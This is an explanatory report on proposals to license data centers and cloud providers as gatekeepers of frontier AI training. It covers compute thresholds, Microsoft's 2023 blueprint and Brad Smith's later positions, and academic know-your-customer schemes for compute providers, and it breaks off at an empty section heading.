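# Licensing data centers and cloud providers as gatekeepers of frontier AI training

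## Why data center operators could act as gatekeepers for AI training

Governments could oversee the most capable AI models by licensing data centers and cloud providers. Under this proposal, companies that run very large collections of AI chips would need a government permit. To keep it, they would have to check who uses the chips, keep records, report the largest jobs and turn away customers who lack the required approval. Governments would oversee AI developers through these companies because the developers depend on their machines. Microsoft proposed a license of this kind in 2023, and researchers and governments have since proposed several other versions, many of which include only some of these duties.

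The proposals start from a practical constraint. Training a leading model takes an amount of computing power, or compute, that few companies can assemble.

### How developers train a large model

A large AI model is a network of simple processing units. Each connection between units has an adjustable number, called a weight. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples and changes the weights slightly whenever the network makes a mistake. In pre-training, the first and most computationally intensive stage, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

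Developers need many chips to finish a large training run in a useful amount of time. Analysts often measure computing capacity against one chip, Nvidia's H100, which can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, the cutoff in many proposals, would take a single H100 roughly 1,600 years. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime.

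Developers therefore split the work across many chips at once. The chips all adjust the weights of the same model, so they have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections, and developers usually put them in one place for this reason. A group of computers linked in this way is called a cluster. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. An Epoch AI researcher told Transformer that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 chips.

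### Who supplies the computing power

Several companies can be involved in supplying an AI developer with computing power. Nvidia supplied the chips for OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe, a data center developer, and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the site, according to a news report that the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes. Oracle, a cloud company, agreed to lease the site for 15 years, fill it with chips and lease the computing power to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the finished site has the capacity of about a million H100s, draws 824 megawatts for its computers and cost $31.2 billion.

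A law about "data center operators" would have to specify which of these companies it covers. Crusoe and Blue Owl own the buildings, but Oracle owns the machines and decides who may use them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "compute provider" instead, meaning a company that makes computing power available to paying customers or to its own staff. This definition puts the duties on Oracle. It also covers a company like Meta, which has no cloud business but owns huge numbers of chips.

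Much of the industry rents its computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The usual arrangement is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent remote servers, storage and networks and run their own software on them. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, by contrast, belong to companies that own their chips. Such a company is called a captive provider because it is the same firm as the developer it serves or has close ties to it. Some companies supply both themselves and other developers. SpaceX, for example, trains its own models and also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

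Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### Why compute is easier to control than other inputs

AI developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for regulating compute. It compares these inputs and concludes that compute is the easiest to govern.

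One argument for licensing data centers is that large ones are hard to hide. They need industrial buildings, cooling plants and grid connections, and the biggest consume "as much power as small cities," according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Outsiders can find them in satellite images and permit filings. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Nobody can control published data and algorithms this way, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Inspectors can also measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, whereas nobody has a good measure of research talent, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control it.

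Finally, few firms make the hardware. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. This concentration makes it harder for a developer to acquire many chips unnoticed.

Governments regulate most products after they are finished, but Sastry and colleagues argue that this would not work for the gravest risks from AI, which makes the properties above more important. Training requires an enormous cluster, but a single copy of the trained model may run on a few dozen chips. Once someone has leaked or stolen a model, its copies are very hard to trace, and the thieves may be beyond the reach of the law. A dangerous model would therefore be easiest to notice during training.

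This argument supports controls on compute only for a limited class of harms. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, describe such controls as often blunt and think penalties after the fact are likely to suffice for many problems. They think prevention makes sense where the damage would be too great for anyone to compensate for, as with a catastrophe or a threat to national security. Someone who doubts that AI models pose risks this large has little reason to accept licensing, even if it would work well. Compute controls also have practical limits, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, and some specialized models need little to begin with.

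Finding a data center is also easier than knowing what its owner or customers are doing with it. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that by late 2025 a single Microsoft site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. The same chips can also serve users or run small experiments; OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about equally between research and serving its products. Satellite images can reveal a site's capacity, but a regulator needs the operator's cooperation to learn how the chips are used.

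### Banks, airlines and telephone companies as models

Governments already rely on private companies, which political scientists call regulatory intermediaries, to help them police others. In *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) propose treating regulation as a three-party relationship, in which an intermediary between the regulator and the target may, for instance, monitor the target's behavior.

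Heim and colleagues draw their examples from banking, air travel and telecommunications. Under international rules against money laundering, banks must verify their customers' identities, keep records and act to stop illicit flows of money. Airlines check who their passengers are and must refuse boarding in specified cases. In some countries, telecom operators must keep data about their customers' activities for a set period so that investigators can consult it later. In each case, the company already deals with the people the government wants to know about and controls a service they need.

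Compute providers are in a similar position to banks. They hold contracts and billing data, and they can cut off a customer's access. One provider typically serves several AI developers, which saves the regulator some work. The size of a job helps to separate the few customers of interest from the rest. There are also far fewer companies that can host frontier training runs (runs at or near the largest scale yet attempted) than there are banks.

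The comparison with banks is weakest for captive providers. A bank usually loses little by reporting a suspicious customer, but Google would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in these cases, because both sides profit from rapid progress in AI. They recommend more outside scrutiny and insist that a developer should not escape the rules by labeling its computing as internal. This conflict of interest is a central difficulty for any gatekeeper scheme, because much frontier AI development happens in in-house labs or through close partnerships.

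### Four duties

Proposals tend to combine several possible duties for providers. These duties differ considerably in how much they demand of the provider and how much power they give the government.

The most modest form of gatekeeping is to identify customers. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which come from banking, require a company to verify who a customer is and assess the risk of serving it. For a cloud provider, this could mean finding out which people ultimately own a firm that wants to rent 20,000 chips.

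A record-keeping duty also requires the provider to retain information on what each customer used, such as how many chips and for how many hours. Providers already collect much of this for billing. The records can stay with the company until an investigator has legal grounds to request them, for example to find out who trained a model that caused an accident.

A reporting duty removes that delay by requiring the provider to tell the regulator, without being asked, when a customer is running, or could run, a training job above a set size. The government learns of the run before it begins or while it is under way, but gains no power over it.

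A provider becomes a full gatekeeper only when it has a duty to refuse compute. In the version Heim and colleagues sketch, a provider would withhold compute for a very large run until the developer proved it had notified the government or obtained approval. The provider might also have to halt a run that exceeded its approved size. It would have no basis for refusing unless someone had drawn up a list of forbidden customers or set up a procedure for approving permitted ones.

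### What a license adds, and who would hold it

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule lets any company rent out chips if it checks its customers, while an operator license requires a company to get government permission before it runs a data center or cluster for the covered kinds of AI work. A government can adopt either one without the other. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers and reports on their largest training runs. The order did not create an operator license, and Heim and colleagues point out that it did not explicitly authorize the government to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be used maliciously.

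Licensing is useful mainly because the government can revoke a license. American firms, for example, cannot accept federally insured deposits without a bank charter, and a bank that neglects its legal duties risks losing its charter. Heim and colleagues suggest that compliance with the rules for compute providers could likewise be a condition of keeping an operating license, or of buying the newest chips. A very large company might treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but it could hardly treat the loss of permission to operate that way. However, a regulator might hesitate to close a major data center because doing so would also harm customers who had done nothing wrong.

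Operators are not the only possible license holders, and debates about "licensing AI" often run together three quite different permits.

A government could license AI developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes letting only companies that submit to oversight train potentially risky frontier models, and denying other companies the chips to do so. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a company and its research practices outlast its leading model, which is a reason to regulate companies instead of models, though the paper does not call for this kind of license.

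Alternatively, developers could need permission for each model or training run, much as drug companies need approval for each new drug. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring approval before training, before a developer releases a model's weights for others to download, and before it sells access over the internet. If approval were required before training, the developer would have to make the case that its model is safe before starting work on it.

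To license an operator, a regulator assesses whether the provider is secure, honest and competent enough to carry out its duties, as other regulators do with companies that run water or energy systems. The regulator does not judge any particular model. If developers or training runs also need approval, licensed operators are well placed to enforce this because they can withhold the chips. If neither needs approval, an operator license can still support identity checks, records and reports, but the operator has fewer grounds for refusing anyone.

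### Setting the threshold

To exclude ordinary users, such as a student who rents a few chips, most proposals set a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a rule applies. The standard example is 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), where an operation is a single calculation such as one multiplication or addition.

Thresholds can be set on the total operations in a training run or on the operations per second that a cluster can perform. Biden's order used both. Developers had to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and owners had to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with fast enough internal connections. A cluster running continuously at 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days.

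The amount of compute used in training serves as a proxy for danger. Researchers have found that models improve predictably at their training task as developers use more compute, so a very large run is more likely to produce a model with new and possibly harmful abilities. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls this approach simple but imprecise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists other measures that a law could use, including a model's score on tests of hacking skill and its number of commercial users. Those may track risk more closely, but they are available only after the model has been trained or released, whereas a provider can estimate the size of a training job before deciding whether to accept it.

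A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. When Biden signed his order in October 2023, no publicly known model had used 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. It has projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* argues that the threshold imposes little burden because only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. That may remain true of the very largest runs, but runs above 10^26 operations will become more common, so the burden will grow unless regulators raise the threshold.

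## Microsoft's 2023 proposal to license AI data centers

Microsoft proposed licensing AI data centers in *Governing AI*, a white paper by Brad Smith, its vice chair and president, released on 25 May 2023. Smith makes five recommendations to governments and presents them as early ideas that need more work. Two of them include a license for data center operators. One covers AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, and the other sets out a licensing regime for the most capable AI models.

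The week before, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had asked Congress to license such models, and Smith endorsed the request. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019 and had built a supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, for OpenAI's exclusive use. It had more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, and OpenAI developed GPT-4 there. If Congress had adopted the proposal, Microsoft would have been one of the first companies to need an operator license.

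### Different rules for applications, models and data centers

Smith divides the AI industry into three layers and argues that each needs its own rules, because the companies in each layer control different things.

The top layer consists of applications, the programs that people use, such as ChatGPT. Smith thinks existing law is mostly sufficient here. For example, a bank may not discriminate by race when it grants mortgages, even if a machine makes the decision. Regulators would need more staff who understand AI, but in many areas they would not need new statutes.

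Smith wants new law and a new regulator for the underlying models. Companies would need a license to develop or deploy a "highly capable" model. They would have to notify the regulator before large training runs, look for dangerous abilities, arrange tests by internal and external experts before release, and keep monitoring the model afterwards. Smith would start with a compute threshold to decide which models count. He considers this an imperfect measure and wants to replace it "in short order" with a definition based on what a model can do.

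The bottom layer consists of the data centers where developers train and run these models. Here the operator would need the license.

### Why model licenses would need licensed data centers

In a brief argument for the operator license, Smith writes that enforcing the model licenses effectively would require going "one layer deeper" in the technology, to the data centers. He calls these sites "an effective control point" because developers depend on them.

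He does not describe how the control would work, but the rest of the scheme suggests how. A regulator that licensed only developers would depend on them to identify themselves. Under the blueprint, developers would also have to use licensed data centers, so a developer without a license would need help from an operator that would risk losing its own license. The operator could also see how much compute the developer was using, which the regulator might otherwise never learn.

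The recommendation on critical infrastructure includes a separate reason to license data centers. Smith wants AI systems that run power grids, water supplies or traffic to have "safety brakes", so that people can shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. He compares them to the elevator brake that won the public's trust in 1854, when Elisha Otis cut the cable of his own machine in front of a crowd and the brake caught it. A power company would have one brake in its own application. The data center operator would have a second in case the first failed, so such systems could run only in licensed data centers.

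These two arguments imply licensing different data centers. Enforcing the model licenses requires licensing the few that host the most capable models. The brake requirement would apply to AI systems that affect large networks, process or direct physical inputs and outputs, act at least partly on their own, and could cause large-scale harm. Smith offers these criteria as a starting point, and none refers to compute. A utility might therefore need a licensed data center for a system much smaller than GPT-4.

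### What an operator would have to show

To get a license, an operator would have to demonstrate technical capabilities in cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture. It would "potentially" also have to show that it complies with export controls, the rules governing which foreign buyers may receive American technology. Smith sets no standard for any of these requirements. He comes closest for critical infrastructure, where the operator would have to design its system so that people could intervene from the data center.

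Licensed operators would then have continuing duties:

- They would protect highly capable models from attackers and exchange intelligence about threats with the developer and the regulator.
- In certain cases, such as sensitive uses, they would have to know which customers were using a model.
- They could help to enforce export controls as these changed, including any controls on the models themselves.
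- They would maintain the second safety brake for AI systems that run critical infrastructure.

The proposed duties are mostly about security. They would protect a developer's model from theft and the public from a malfunctioning system, but they would require little of an operator whose customer is breaking the rules. Gatekeeper proposals tend to combine four duties: identifying customers, keeping records, reporting large jobs and refusing compute. Smith clearly asks only for the first, and only in some cases.

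Smith also leaves out several things that a statute would need. He sets a threshold for models but none for data centers, so whether an operator needs a license would depend on what its customers run, which it may not know. He mentions no penalties and no power to revoke a license. He also makes no special provision for captive providers, such as Microsoft in its work for OpenAI.

### Know your cloud, customer and content

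Smith takes the know-your-customer principle from banking and extends it into what he calls "KY3C," for knowing one's cloud, customers and content.

"Know your cloud" would require developers to make sure that their models are in a licensed data center. In banking, the bank checks the customer, but here the customer would also check the company that serves it. Without this duty, operator licensing would have a large gap, because developers could use an unlicensed data center.

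"Know your customer" applies to whichever company deals with the customer directly, which could be the developer, the application provider or the cloud operator. Smith leaves open who should collect and keep the data. By "customers" he mainly means people who use a finished model. Checks on them might catch someone who uses a model to commit fraud, but would not necessarily show the government who is renting 20,000 chips to train a new one.

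"Know your content" means people should be able to tell when AI produced a video or audio recording, for example from a label. It places no duty on data center operators.

### What the blueprint leaves unclear about training runs

Smith is inconsistent about whether a data center would need a license if its customers only trained models there. The sentence that introduces the requirement covers data centers used for the "testing or deployment" of highly capable models, but this narrower phrase is probably a slip. The chart that summarizes the scheme has a license for "training and deployment," and just before the narrower phrase Smith refers to data centers where companies develop and deploy models. He again mentioned both in his launch speech, which Microsoft released as a podcast episode also titled *Governing AI*. Fortune (2023) reported that day that the license would cover data centers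 that train and run the models.

Smith explains that GPT-4 runs in data centers in multiple countries, and that these do not need the same highly specialized infrastructure as the site where OpenAI built it. A license only for deployment would therefore apply to many more sites than a license for training, but it could miss the training site, where a regulator has the best chance of noticing a dangerous model early. Someone could also steal a model after training but before deployment.

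The blueprint is tentative about reporting compute use. Smith describes it as "one possible approach" that substantial uses of compute should be reported to a regulator if they look like large training runs, and he does not give a figure for "substantial." He is firmer about developers, who would have to give notice of large runs as part of their own license. With both reports, a regulator could investigate any large run that an operator had reported but no developer had announced. Reporting by operators is arguably the part of the proposal that would most improve oversight of training.

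He suggests that operators who know their customers can "help regulators get comfortable" that developers have obtained the right licenses. This implies that operators would check for a license, and a rule confining powerful models to licensed data centers would achieve little if those data centers accepted unlicensed models. But he does not specify whether an operator that finds no license should refuse the customer, report the customer or wait for instructions. He spells out only one power to stop anything, the safety brake, which is for systems that already control infrastructure.

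### Who could qualify for a license

A license of this kind could favor companies that already own large data centers, including Microsoft. Smith responds that developers would have "several vendors from which to choose" and could also build or operate their own infrastructure if it met the same standards. Companies that run critical infrastructure could do the same, and Smith adds that a license holder need not be a "hyperscale cloud provider such as Microsoft." In the launch speech, he claimed that any company can build and operate its own data center.

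The scheme does not limit the number of licenses, so the assurances are legally sound, but their practical value depends on what the data center is for. A power company could plausibly build a secure site for its control software, and Smith pointed out that many infrastructure companies already run their own. A site for frontier training can cost tens of billions of dollars, as the one in Abilene did. The right to build its own would therefore be worth little to a new AI developer, which in practice would have to choose among licensed cloud companies.

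### Smith's Senate testimony in September 2023

On 12 September 2023 Smith testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, had drafted a bipartisan framework that would license companies engaged in high-risk AI development and create an independent body to oversee them. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023), Smith supported the framework and repeated his call for an operator license, but changed several details.

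| Subject | Blueprint, May 2023 | Written testimony, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks by operators | A continuing duty in certain cases, such as sensitive uses | A condition of the license |
| Export-control compliance | "Potentially" a condition of the license | Not among the conditions; Smith wants new export controls alongside the license |
| Notice of large training runs | Expected of developers; operators might also report heavy use of compute | Possibly required of developers; no report by operators |

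Smith also stated more plainly that developers of highly capable models would have to use licensed cloud infrastructure. The September version was thus stricter about who may host a model but weaker on the oversight of training. The customer checks were also less strict than the list of license conditions suggests, because elsewhere in the testimony Smith wrote only that they "might be appropriate" for high-risk or sensitive uses. Their purpose was still to keep criminals from using AI applications.

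Smith narrowed the scheme further when he answered questions. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether companies would need a license to train a model, sell access to it or deploy it. Smith replied that it should mostly be a license to deploy. He compared a new model to a new Boeing aircraft, which the aviation regulator certifies before an airline may fly it. Developers might have to tell an independent authority when a training run begins and ends, but they would not need permission to train.

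This answer matters for the role of data centers. In May, Smith had written of licenses to "develop or deploy" a model. If developers need a license only to deploy, a data center operator has no license to check when a customer starts a training run, and so no grounds for refusing the run. It could check only when the customer wanted to deploy the model.

Smith also raised a problem with licensing only the largest models. A university researcher might create an open-source model, which anybody can download, that needs few chips and does only four things well. If one of those things were helping to create a dangerous virus, the model would need controls too. Smith said that Microsoft was trying to build safety systems into its data centers to prevent such harm even when customers ran open-source models. Those systems would help only while the model stayed in such a data center. Ossoff observed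 that a trained model is easy to move and could end up on a device with no internet connection. Smith conceded that countries would have to coordinate, and expected this to begin among like-minded governments. He defended customer checks by pointing to banking, where they had done "a lot of good" without being perfect.

At the hearing, Smith also suggested a new use for the operator license. If the US government had qualms about a country but still wanted American technology there, it might let Nvidia export chips to a data center run by a trusted, licensed company that checked its customers and ruled out certain uses. The license would then help American companies sell abroad as well as restrain them. Blumenthal drew a stricter conclusion from the same idea, saying that a company that leases out a supercomputer needs to make sure its customer is not the Chinese military. Smith's own proposals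 had barely addressed checks on the people who rent computing power.

### Microsoft's position since then

Microsoft repeated the proposal in a British edition of the blueprint. As far as is publicly known, it has neither renewed nor withdrawn its call for operator licenses since then.

The British edition, Microsoft's *Governing AI*, is undated but came out after the UK hosted the first global summit on AI safety in November 2023. It retains KY3C, the chart with licensed data centers, and the rule that AI systems in charge of critical infrastructure may run only in licensed data centers. The text around the chart is milder. In May 2023, Smith had written that the most capable models would require "new regulations and licensing," but in the British edition they require only "new regulations." The same passage no longer calls for a new agency, and Microsoft welcomes the British government's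 plan to rely on existing regulators. The company may have adapted its text to British policy, so these edits are weak evidence that it changed its mind.

In early 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024) reports that Microsoft, in a filing of 29 April, asked the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements." Microsoft wanted narrower checks that would collect less data from customers. This is consistent with the blueprint, which had limited customer checks to certain cases, but it suggests that Microsoft's support for the banking model did not extend to collecting information on everyone who rents a server.

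In 2025 Microsoft's public requests to Washington were mostly about building and selling more. Axios (2025) reported in March that the company had used its submission on the Trump administration's AI plan to ask for investment in AI infrastructure. Reuters' *Microsoft to urge senators to speed permitting for AI* (2025) describes testimony in which Smith sought faster federal permits for AI's energy needs and more government data for training. Microsoft's testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee again divided AI into layers and put the company's spending on the infrastructure layer at more than $80 billion that fiscal year. Smith had asked senators for "a new generation of export controls" in 2023, but in July 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025), he warned against new controls that could hold back American sellers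 of AI services.

Smith's tone on regulation had also changed by 2026, at least on some subjects. In the blueprint, he had argued that society should not leave the risks of highly capable models to companies' "good judgment and self-restraint alone." In February 2026, he argued that AI companies can behave well without being legally required to, for example on child safety and the future of work (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). Neither example concerns data centers, so the remark does not show what he thinks of operator licenses.

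Smith returned to the subject of government authority that summer, after the Commerce Department used export-control law in June to withdraw two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. "Without rules, businesses can't plan," he said, as quoted in The Next Web's *Microsoft's Brad Smith* (2026). He told Fortune (2026) that the government lacked the tools it needed, but urged it not to be "heavy-handed." A June executive order had set up a voluntary review of new models and avoided formal licensing. An operator license would give the government the kind of clear legal tool Smith said it lacked, though he might now consider it too heavy-handed.

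## The academic design for customer checks by compute providers

Microsoft's blueprint contained little about checking the people who rent computing power. Two academic papers developed that part of the idea. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, October 2023) proposed that the US government make compute providers identify every customer who uses a very large amount of compute. Egan and Heim then joined six co-authors on *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., March 2024), which describes more broadly what a provider could do for a regulator.

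### Why renting out chips gives more control than selling them

Egan and Heim began with a gap in US export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a cloud provider, which had no duty to identify its customers. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a spring 2026 commentary in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of Shenzhen University, which used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. This became known only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

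A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned such rentals. Egan and Heim opposed a ban because they expected it to drive customers away from American cloud companies and push China to build its own computing capacity. They also thought renting gave the United States an advantage over exporting chips, since a cloud provider keeps the chip, knows how many hours each customer uses, and can limit or end access at any time. Once a chip is exported, the seller cannot take it back or control its use, and the buyer can combine it with others in a cluster.

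In December 2023, Heim and Egan repeated the argument in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. They rated the ability to adjust or stop a customer's use as "high" for cloud access and nonexistent for exported chips. But they called control over who uses the chips and for what only "possible" through the cloud, because it depends on customer checks and on what a provider can infer from the amount of compute.

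The provider would have to use this power in time, before the customer downloaded the finished model.

### The four recommendations

Egan and Heim first recommend a compute threshold, so that the checks apply only to the largest users. The threshold would count total operations, because providers can calculate these from the chip-hours they already bill for. They suggested starting at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, which would have covered a handful of models. The government would review the threshold regularly with industry. It might lower the threshold as better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a dangerous model, or raise it if society became better at coping with such models. By December, Egan and Heim had endorsed the higher threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's order.

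The second recommendation would require providers to verify the identity of customers above the threshold, look for fraud, keep records and report any customer who matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. Providers would not have to report every large training run.

Egan and Heim also want a new unit in the Commerce Department to design and enforce the scheme with industry. They worry that officials would know much less than the companies they supervise, and that the companies might come to dominate the regulator. The history of banking suggests that the unit would also need to impose real penalties. US banks became subject to reporting duties in the early 1970s, but for more than a decade regulators did not enforce them and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, although customers also tried harder to avoid being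 reported.

The last recommendation is to reach agreement with partner countries. If the United States acted alone, customers could move to providers elsewhere, and American firms would lose business with no gain in safety. Egan and Heim propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. They recommend starting with diplomacy, though the United States could ultimately withhold chips from countries that refused to take part.

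### Four roles for a provider

Egan and Heim concentrate on identifying customers. The later paper gives compute providers four roles, and identity checks are one part of the third.

As a securer, a provider protects its customers' models, for instance by keeping thieves from copying the weights. Heim and colleagues think that current security at many providers, combined with good practice by the customer, can stop most opportunistic attackers but is almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

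As a record keeper, the provider retains data on its customers and the compute they use, so that investigators could, for example, trace who developed an AI system that caused financial losses.

As a verifier, a compute provider checks what customers say about themselves and their work. If a developer claimed to have trained several small models that did not have to be reported to the government, the provider could compare this claim with the developer's use of compute.

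A provider acting as an enforcer restricts access. For example, it might slow down a suspicious job until the regulator has investigated, much as a bank may hold a payment for review.

Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a separate matter. They would have providers mostly report suspected violations, but accept that large training runs may justify automatic reports. They also want to keep verification apart from enforcement. For example, a provider might have to cut off a customer because of intelligence from the police, and a regulator might respond to a violation the provider found with a penalty other than cutting off the customer.

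### From first request to refusal

Suppose a start-up asks a cloud company for 40,000 H100 chips, and the threshold is 10^26 operations. Together, the two papers describe most of the steps in checking such a customer, though neither follows one customer through the whole process.

An order of this size is too large to place online, so the start-up would probably have to negotiate with the provider's sales staff, and the provider would know about the order before the work began. The provider would ask for proof of incorporation, a tax number and a list of directors. It would also ask for the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity document number of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. It would check the answers against government registers and ask in general terms what the chips were for.

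Next, the provider would assess the risk. It would check for the start-up on sanctions lists and the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organizations that American firms may not supply with certain goods without a license. Other warning signs include directors who work for research institutions in a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. The provider would report a match to the government. If the start-up could not explain where its money came from, it might lose access. Egan and Heim also want BIS to change the export rules to require providers to refuse above-threshold compute to any company on the Entity List that lacked an export license.

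A customer's needs are not always clear at the start, so the provider would also keep a running total of the computation used. It would multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach and the time in use. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, an H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second, half its low-precision maximum. If the start-up's 40,000 chips averaged 30% of that speed, they would use about 1% of the threshold each day. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which the start-up would reach after about 48 and 77 days. It would reach the threshold itself after about 96 days, and the provider would then end its access unless the start-up had completed the identity checks.

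Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a start-up that passed the checks could train a model without anyone's approval. Providers would refuse customers who failed the checks or were on a forbidden list, and would stop serving any customer if the regulator told them to. If the government later made safety standards mandatory, providers could check for compliance with those too.

If the law required customers to notify the government, Heim and colleagues would add failure to do so as a reason to refuse service. If the start-up said it owed no notice because it was training only small models, the provider would check this against its data on the chips, ask for an explanation of any mismatch and refer the case to the regulator. How well a provider can distinguish one kind of work from another is a separate technical question.

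A customer's running compute total is too crude to justify halting a run on its own. It includes compute used for failed experiments and for serving a finished model to the public. Egan and Heim note that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as the training run. A customer could therefore pass the threshold without any single run coming close to it. An unnecessary identity check would do little harm, but mistakenly stopping the customer's work could do a lot.

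### Splitting an order and protecting privacy

A start-up that expected a refusal could divide its work among several providers and stay below the threshold at each. Bank customers similarly split up cash transactions when banks had to report those above $10,000. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about customers, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. They recommend official guidance on what the law allows, along with a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

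Later papers build on these ideas but do not fully close the gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a refused customer could also spread its work over several countries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have providers report each customer's total compute to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. BIS could then add up a customer's use across providers, but the start-up's 96-day run could begin and end between two reports.

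*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites another objection, from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, that customer checks by cloud providers conflict with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues reply that the checks would affect a small number of large companies, and that data protection law mainly protects individuals. This is a good answer for data on chip use, but it works less well for Egan and Heim's own list of questions, which includes the home addresses and identity numbers of a company's owners.

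### What a provider would need before it could halt a run

Cutting off a customer is technically easy, and providers already do it when someone breaks their terms of service. According to Heim and colleagues, the missing parts are legal and administrative. They list three:

- formal rules on when AI developers may and may not use compute at a given scale
- formal channels of communication between providers and regulators
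- a clear division of roles and authority between government and industry

Without the rules, a provider would have to decide for itself which runs were too dangerous. It would also need a way to learn from the regulator when a developer had received or lost an approval. The division of authority matters most when something goes wrong. If a provider stopped a run worth tens of millions of dollars because of a false alarm, the developer would want to know who made the decision and how to challenge it, so Heim and colleagues call for a process of appeal and correction.

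They suggest that the power to halt runs could belong to a wider system of developer licenses and risk assessments before training and deployment, but the paper does not design that system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and would legally require providers to deny unverified users compute above the threshold.

### The gap in US law

Heim and colleagues find that US law gives the government much more power over foreign customers than over American ones. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can control transactions with foreign persons after declaring a national emergency. Biden's order used this law to require reports on foreign customers who train large models. The government could also use it for stronger controls, but it would have to keep the emergency in force indefinitely, which critics could call an abuse of the law.

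The emergency law does not cover an American start-up that rents chips from an American provider. For domestic companies, Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information to assess the country's industrial base. Heim and colleagues conclude that this falls short of a permanent system for sharing and checking information, and expect that Congress would have to pass new legislation. Five months earlier, Egan and Heim had thought that the president could set up their scheme by executive order.

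The proposed export rule for companies on the Entity List also had an uncertain legal basis, because BIS did not regard cloud services as exports. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give BIS authority over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS has since acted without waiting for a new law, and now requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. These measures address foreign access but not the domestic gap.

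### A cautious view of operator licenses

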